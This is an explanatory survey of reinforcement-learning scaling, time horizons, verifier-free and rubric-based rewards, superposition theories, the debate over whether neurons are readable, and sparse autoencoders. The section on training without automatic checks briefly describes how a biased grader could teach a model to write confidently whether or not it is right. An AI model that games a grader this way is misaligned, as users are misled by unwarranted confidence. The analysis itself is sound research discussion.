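The experiments by Khatri and colleagues give another reason not to treat 10,000 as a constant. When $B$ is 2, quadrupling the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. This fourfold range is not equivalent to OpenAI's 10,000-fold range, because Khatri and colleagues left out the earliest phase of training and measured gains relative to one run's ceiling. But if a single recipe can reach most of its possible gain so quickly, OpenAI's steady rise over a 10,000-fold increase may have depended on new problems and better methods along the way. Future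 returns would then depend on how fast developers can supply more of both.

### What has happened since October 2025

Ord thought that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that scaling would then no longer be cheap. He also expected AI progress to slow, but called this a secondary claim. Progress has not slowed so far. The longest 50% time horizon METR has measured rose from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to 27 hours, though the later measurement used a newer set of tasks.

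That growth could still have come from longer and more expensive reasoning, as Ord's argument implies, so results with a limit on tokens are more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the 4.7-month trend predicted.

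This is evidence against the idea that gains at a fixed length are too small to matter, but it isn't decisive, because earlier models may have stopped well short of the limit, leaving later ones room to reason for longer. The result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than from larger models or better pretraining. If Anthropic's larger Mythos models owe much of their lead to their size, Ord was wrong mainly about pretraining.

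Developers are still pursuing large runs. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs while it tightened safety and security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August 2026. This does not settle Ord's point about cost, because a model can improve quickly while each of its best answers becomes more expensive.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

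Testing a model without written reasoning is one way to see how much that reasoning contributes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without using any reasoning tokens. The main estimate uses 31 sets of short-answer questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and programming. The 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK institute's estimate for mathematics alone was 30 minutes.

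The range depends heavily on an assumption about long problems, because the suite had too few of them to show where Astra starts to fail. Astra answered nearly everything correctly in ten of the full suite's 37 question sets. The raw fit gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of problems that take people two to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered this to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from eight minutes to an hour. Other plausible choices for the number and length of the imaginary sets gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

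A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes is 40 to 110 times shorter than METR's 27 hours. Written reasoning explains only part of this gap. METR's agents can also run programs, read error messages and correct their mistakes, which is impossible in a single immediate answer. The two sets of tasks also differ. Still, a gap this large suggests that models can do very long tasks only because they work through them in many steps, which supports Ord's emphasis on inference.

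The trend supports the other side, because it suggests that models improved even faster without written reasoning than with it. GPT-5.5, a model from the spring of 2026, had a horizon of about three minutes on the short-answer questions, so Astra's is five to 13 times as long. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the ordinary horizon would have grown less than threefold between April and September. But the interval for GPT-5.5 ran from under one minute to 62 minutes, so the true increase on the short-answer questions could be much smaller.

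Reinforcement learning may not have caused the improvement either. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* suggests that Astra benefits from looping, which means passing activations through some of the same layers more than once before answering. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model being more capable in general. Either way, developers can still make the model itself more capable without customers having to pay for extra tokens.

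### Training where no automatic check exists

Reasoning training began with mathematics and programming because it requires grading a very large number of answers, and programs can grade them in those fields. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every step, or about 1.6 million answers over 200 steps. At five minutes per answer, a person would need about 68 working years to grade them. A program can compare numbers or run tests with very little compute, and it applies the same standard every time.

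For other tasks, developers can have a model grade the answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric, as DeepSeek-AI did with V4. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Native Reasoning Models* that good rubrics are hard to write and that the grading model's ability and biases limit what the model being trained can learn. If the grading model gives slightly higher grades to confident prose, for instance, millions of graded answers will teach the other model to write confidently whether or not it is right. Rewarding a model instead for its own confidence, or for giving the same answer across attempts, can reinforce its existing errors and make its answers less varied.

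Wang and colleagues' method needs only questions with reference answers, not a judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward depends on how much that reasoning raises the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer. The reward is zero if the reasoning does no better than answering without any.

The way token probabilities are combined into a reward affects which reasoning training favours. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and the model already gives nine of them a probability of 95% but the crucial tenth only 5%. If good reasoning raises the tenth to 50%, the average probability rises only from 86% to 90.5%. Wang and colleagues instead weight each token's probability by the inverse of its original value, which in this example raises the total from 10 to 19. The weighted reward therefore favours reasoning that helps with the difficult part of the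 answer. Plain averaging could also make training collapse into empty reasoning.

Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 200,000 questions and answers using a method that needs no checker. The method beat both ordinary fine-tuning and earlier methods without a checker. But it requires a reference answer, and a task such as writing a business plan has many good answers that look nothing alike. Reasoning that leads to a better plan than the reference could receive a lower reward than reasoning that leads to the reference.

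Another approach is to make more tasks checkable. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated logic puzzles written in ordinary language into statements for the proof checker Lean. For each puzzle, the model argued separately that a claim was true, that it was false and that the facts did not settle it. Lean checked the proofs for the first two, and the model received a separate reward for each line of argument and another for the final answer. Average scores on six benchmarks were 1.8% to 6.4% higher than those of the best competing methods, depending on the model. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the translated premises, but not that the translation is faithful. Most professional work also contains no claim that anyone could translate this way.

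### Whether skills carry over

Developers would need fewer new kinds of reward if training models on mathematics also made them better at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems and tested both on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

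Comparing how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training suggests a reason. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search every time. Skill carries over to another field if training favours a strategy that also works there, but performance falls if that field needs a strategy that training has made rare. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, so training did not only narrow the choice.

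To test transfer convincingly, researchers would start with one base model and train it only on tasks with automatic checks. Before training, they would choose unrelated tasks, such as planning an experiment or editing a report, and have experts grade the results without knowing which version produced them. Every version would get the same number of tokens. Scores that kept rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, in more than one family of models, would show transfer. Cheng and colleagues came closest to this when they extended their scaling curves to new fields, but their predictions were less reliable there than in mathematics.

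### What each view implies for 2027 to 2030

Once reinforcement learning takes up half of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which has recently grown fivefold a year. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute grew about a hundredfold in the year or so from o1 to GPT-5. Since gains depend on the logarithm of compute, they would now come about a third as fast. On Ord's figures, four years of fivefold growth would multiply reinforcement learning compute by 625 and add a little under half of a GPT-sized step by the end of 2030. With the commenter's milder slope, the gain would be 0.7 to 0.9 of a step.

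Using more inference would add further progress. If consumers accept prices ten times higher and the cost of a token falls about threefold a year, as Ord assumes, they could use about 1,000 times more inference in four years, or one full step. On this view, progress would continue, but more slowly than in 2026, and customers with large budgets would get the best results.

The saturating curve implies less regular progress. With fivefold growth a year and $B$ at 2, a fixed recipe would go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain in about ten months. Developers would therefore need to raise the ceiling several times before 2030, using larger models, longer answers or new collections of tasks. If new tasks ran short, scores at a fixed token limit would flatten even if spending kept rising.

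Ord's critics expect customers to pay more because the tasks will be worth more. At $50 an hour, 27 hours of skilled work costs $1,350. An agent that succeeds half the time could use several hundred dollars of compute per attempt and still be cheaper, provided that checking its work doesn't take long. If the critics are right, spending per task will rise with the time horizon, and the recent doubling rate could last until the supply of chips or money limits it.

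How widely reasoning training helps depends on how well skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to less checkable ones. The gap between programming and less checkable work should widen every year until 2030 if skills transfer poorly and models remain weak judges of such work. With good transfer, results on METR's judgment tasks should improve about as fast as results on its checkable tasks by 2027 or 2028.

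## Features and superposition: how models may store concepts

Scaling curves show how much models improve with compute, but not what a larger model has that a smaller one lacks. Several explanations of this difference start from features, the properties that a model represents internally. These explanations rest on two hypotheses, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

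The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum:

$$\mathbf{a} = x_1\mathbf{w}_1 + x_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + x_n\mathbf{w}_n$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction. The best-known example of a feature direction comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. Linear features are easy for a model to use because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

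Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others.

Researchers often infer superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes of polysemanticity. In the simplest case, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, even though the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

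Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not in another. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so its individual dimensions have no special status. The stream is also much narrower than the feed-forward layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each feed-forward layer has about 1.2 million neurons, but the stream has only 7,168 dimensions. It must use them to distinguish about 128,000 tokens as well as to represent anything more abstract.

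### Why superposition needs sparsity

Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where overlap is the dot product of two vectors of length one. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. An overlap as large as 0.1 occurs in roughly one pair in six billion. A million random directions form 500 billion pairs, so fewer than a hundred pairs would overlap that much.

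There is therefore plenty of room for directions, but reading them is harder. Suppose $k$ features are active at strength 1, and the model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Each active feature adds a small random error to the readings of all the others. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number:

$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{k/m}$$

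The table shows what happens in 4,096 dimensions if the model treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that the feature is present.

| Features active at once | Typical noise | False alarms per million inactive features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | about 310,000 |

A model can store a huge number of features in superposition only if it uses few of them at a time. When 50 features are active, the model can identify almost perfectly which of a million possible features are present, but when 4,000 are active, the noise is as large as the signal.

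Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. Their toy model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x + b)$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the model had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

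In a regular pentagon with corners at distance 1 from the centre, the directions to neighbouring corners have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active, its two neighbours therefore read 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the positive ones. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. If each of the five features is independently present 10% of the time, two or more are active in only about 8% of cases, so these errors do little harm overall.

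Elhage and colleagues also showed that toy models can compute with features in superposition, for instance to find their absolute values. They suggested that real networks may noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones, but thought it very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

If they do generalise, even a perfect list of features wouldn't make a model's parameters easy to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features in different layers interact through the narrow residual stream, which can create strong links between unrelated features. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

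### Scaling as learning ever rarer skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the frequency of skills rather than from geometry. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, or quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most frequently useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

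If every unlearned skill costs the same extra loss whenever a token calls for it, then a model with the first $n$ skills has an avoidable loss proportional to the total frequency of the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to model size, so loss falls as a power law in parameter count with exponent $\alpha$. Now suppose a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens then has a frequency proportional to $1/D$, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

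These predictions roughly fit the Chinchilla scaling law. Given its parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28. This small underestimate may be part of a pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which, under the theory, should equal the data exponent.

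Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers then studied Pythia, a family of open language models. Loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six model sizes, but the seventh model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the trend. To find skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Many groups were coherent, including one of tokens that continued number sequences.

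Given the measured exponent, the theory predicts that group sizes fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The actual slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but equally consistent with the slope of −1.34 implied by Chinchilla's exponent, so the test can't rule out much.

The assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is harder to defend. On most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several skills, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Skills also seem to build on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory typically treats skills as independent, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component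 tasks before the tasks that combine them. If so, frequency alone would poorly predict the order in which models learn skills.

### Scaling as less overlap

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore attribute the same curves to interference between features. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features and varied a training setting to control how much superposition it developed.

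With weak superposition, the model stored only the most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition it stored every feature, and the loss came from overlap. Typical overlaps have a size of $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the toy model's loss is a squared error, so

$$L \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{m}$$

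Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs, unless the frequencies fall very steeply. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can stay nearly perpendicular, and rarer features beyond that number overlap more. In the notation above, the exponent becomes roughly $2\alpha$ when that is larger than 1.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. Squared overlaps between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from how parameters grow with width.

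The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Random directions also have squared overlaps of $1/m$, so we can infer little from that finding about what training did. The Chinchilla figure is the known parameter exponent multiplied by 2.52, so any theory that explains the known exponent would match it too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements concern only the output end of the model and don't identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network.

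At least for tokens, one result suggests that models overlap features rather than ignore the rare ones. A token's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about zero. If models stored only the most common tokens, extra width would barely help, yet it helps a lot. The quantization model avoids this problem only if skill frequencies fall more steeply than token frequencies.

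### What each theory implies for larger models

If the quantization model is right, progress in pretraining depends on having enough examples of rare skills in the training text. With $\alpha$ at 0.34, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but 22 times the text. Training on the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text, rather than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion, would supply enough examples for about five times as many skills and cut the avoidable loss due to limited data by a little over 40%.

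After that, training on the same text again wouldn't help much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to repeated text, assuming that repetition creates no new rare skills. Developers would have to find or generate examples of what public text rarely contains, or let models practise rare skills in reinforcement learning. Better architectures could also help, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a design that can express more kinds of computation should scale better. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This isn't yet possible for most abilities that matter, because nobody has a reliable list of skills.

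If overlap dominates, developers need wider models, which are expensive. At Chinchilla's proportions, doubling the width takes about 5.7 times the parameters, and about 33 times the compute if the training text grows by the same factor. Liu and colleagues think this kind of scaling is near its limit because it is inefficient. Between 70 and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers instead of width. The theory doesn't predict how much that helps, and it doesn't cover the experts that make up most of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters.

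Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. They point to nGPT, a design that keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster. If they are right, the changes that make models more efficient could also make them harder to interpret.

Both theories explain loss, which is only loosely related to the time horizons in most forecasts. Training models with equal parameter counts but different widths would help distinguish them, since width has a special role only in the overlap theory.

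### Goodfire's case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. He revisits InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons.

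One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In another classic example, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

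His strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. When he retrained the network with modern architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but didn't mix unrelated concepts.

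Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

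For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

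Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. For each token, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen by the router to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe what each one did. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. For strong activations, simulating a removed neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

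### Weak activations and easy comparisons

A 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds, because much of a model's loss is unavoidable. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss would rise by the same percentage if it had half the parameters and half the training text, and therefore a quarter of the compute. The constants would differ for Qwen, but the comparison suggests that weak activations contribute a useful part of the model's knowledge. Average loss also barely reflects damage to rare abilities. If the loss on one token in a thousand rose by 5, enough to ruin the prediction, the average would rise by only 0.005.

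The sparsity figure also leaves out part of the model. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire left the expert that runs on every token unchanged. When that expert's neurons are counted too, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model would lower this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

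inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the 2.9% limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, and it rose with size in all four families of models without experts. Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining one prediction would mean following more of them in each larger model.

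Random text makes the 95% figure easier to reach. A description as vague as "US geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones, but it wouldn't predict whether the neuron also fires on Utah. A harder and more useful test would include passages on closely related subjects that don't activate the neuron. Also, if a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, only about 2% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron strongly.

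### What superposition can still accommodate

Superposition requires sparse firing, so Goodfire's first result isn't evidence against superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This makes neurons a serious alternative to learned dictionaries, but it doesn't show how many features share each neuron.

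*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, raises a similar issue. It examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Superposition predicts a low rate here too, because sparse features that share a neuron should seldom be active together. A better test would measure how often a neuron contributes unrelated concepts on different occasions.

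The retrained InceptionV1 is harder to reconcile with superposition. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, a better architecture with the same number of neurons shouldn't have removed nearly all of the mixing. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that no single neuron provided. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata's explanation concerns overloaded late layers, so it doesn't account for these findings. Image recognition may also need far fewer features than language.

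Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This would reconcile much of the disagreement, since Goodfire could be right about neurons while Liu and colleagues are right about the unembedding matrix, which reads from the stream. Readable neurons would also fit the linear representation hypothesis, because each neuron writes in a fixed direction.

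Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This is the main weakness of his case, because clear labels for individual neurons explain a model's behaviour only if researchers can also work out what thousands of neurons do together. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

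### Curved and multidimensional features

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring, which takes two dimensions, and that months have a similar structure. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Monday's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's.

The ring of days looks like Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, but its overlaps show which days are close together, whereas the pentagon's overlaps are errors that the model has to filter out. Treating the days as seven separate features would miss their order and might make one two-dimensional feature look like superposition.

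Rings are still compatible with linearity in a broader sense. A July 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. According to the update, it matters more that features combine by addition and grow stronger when scaled up, because researchers would have to start again if features lacked these properties.

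*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges both properties. Hewitt steered a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, and used training to find vectors with unusual effects. A single direction produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one.

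One could object that training found artificial directions that the model never uses by itself. Hewitt replies that directions from other methods, including sparse autoencoders, are no more natural, and asks critics to define what natural means. His results show that a model can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways, so a steering test at one strength doesn't show what the same direction will do at another. They don't show how often the model's own features behave like this in ordinary text, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

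## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and what making them larger does

If a model stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what the features are. They can search for the directions without labeled examples by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations on ordinary text. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them.

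### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength $z_i$ for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The dictionary is the set of all these directions, and there may be millions.

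Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, which would make the result no easier to read than the activation. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

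A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written with the two axis directions, (1, 0) at strength 1.2 and (0, 1) at strength 1.6, or with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty is 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second, so it favors the single direction.

The penalty therefore favours the single direction, even if the model treats the axes as separate features. If one axis stood for French and the other for legal language, the SAE might learn a latent for French legal text. The SAE has a limited number of latents, so this would happen only if the two properties often occurred together in similar proportions. So we can't infer from a low loss that the latents match the units the model uses.

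### Variants and the faults they repair

The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small. In the example, the SAE minimises $(2-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the strength is 1.8 instead of 2, and the reconstruction shrinks to (1.08, 1.44). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found this shrinkage in practice in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept the same latents active and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the SAE's own.

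Gated SAEs address the problem by using one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their strengths (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold, set strengths below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a penalty on the number of active latents. An active latent then incurs the same penalty at strength 1.8 as at strength 2, so the penalty doesn't push its strength down. But a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the training algorithm has to approximate the effect of moving the threshold.

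TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each token. This makes sparsity easy to control, but a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token across a batch. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest strengths, so one token might use 10 latents and another 200.

No variant is best on every measure. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best reconstructions for a given number of active latents, while McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but has mixed results against JumpReLU on how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions. Reconstruction and prediction scores can disagree because a small error in an important direction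 may harm predictions more than a large error elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

### From one layer to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic showed that an SAE could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. Some latents responded to Arabic script, and others to DNA sequences. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used in practice.

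In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results from applying sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

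*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that some latents were surprisingly abstract. One responded to division by zero and to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. For four hand-picked latents, strong activations matched the labels well, but weak ones were less specific. The researchers found it harder to measure how often a latent failed to activate on text that its label covered.

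In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five sixths of the way through the model. They then replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-4 predicted text. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance by a common score that compares this drop in prediction quality with the drop from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations ruins GPT-4's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

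In their other comparison, replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so this loss is equivalent to about 17 months of growth.

### Splitting, absorption and dead latents

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has a latent for tourist attractions that responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, while the largest has one for the Golden Gate Bridge alone. In the largest dictionary, the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activates latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of particular bridges, and landmarks. Anyone checking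 whether the model is representing bridges would have to decide which of these latents to count.

Absorption leaves gaps in a latent's coverage. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by including the S property in the "snake" direction. The general latent then stays at zero on "snake", so a monitor that checks only that latent would miss the S property, even though the information is still in the model's activation.

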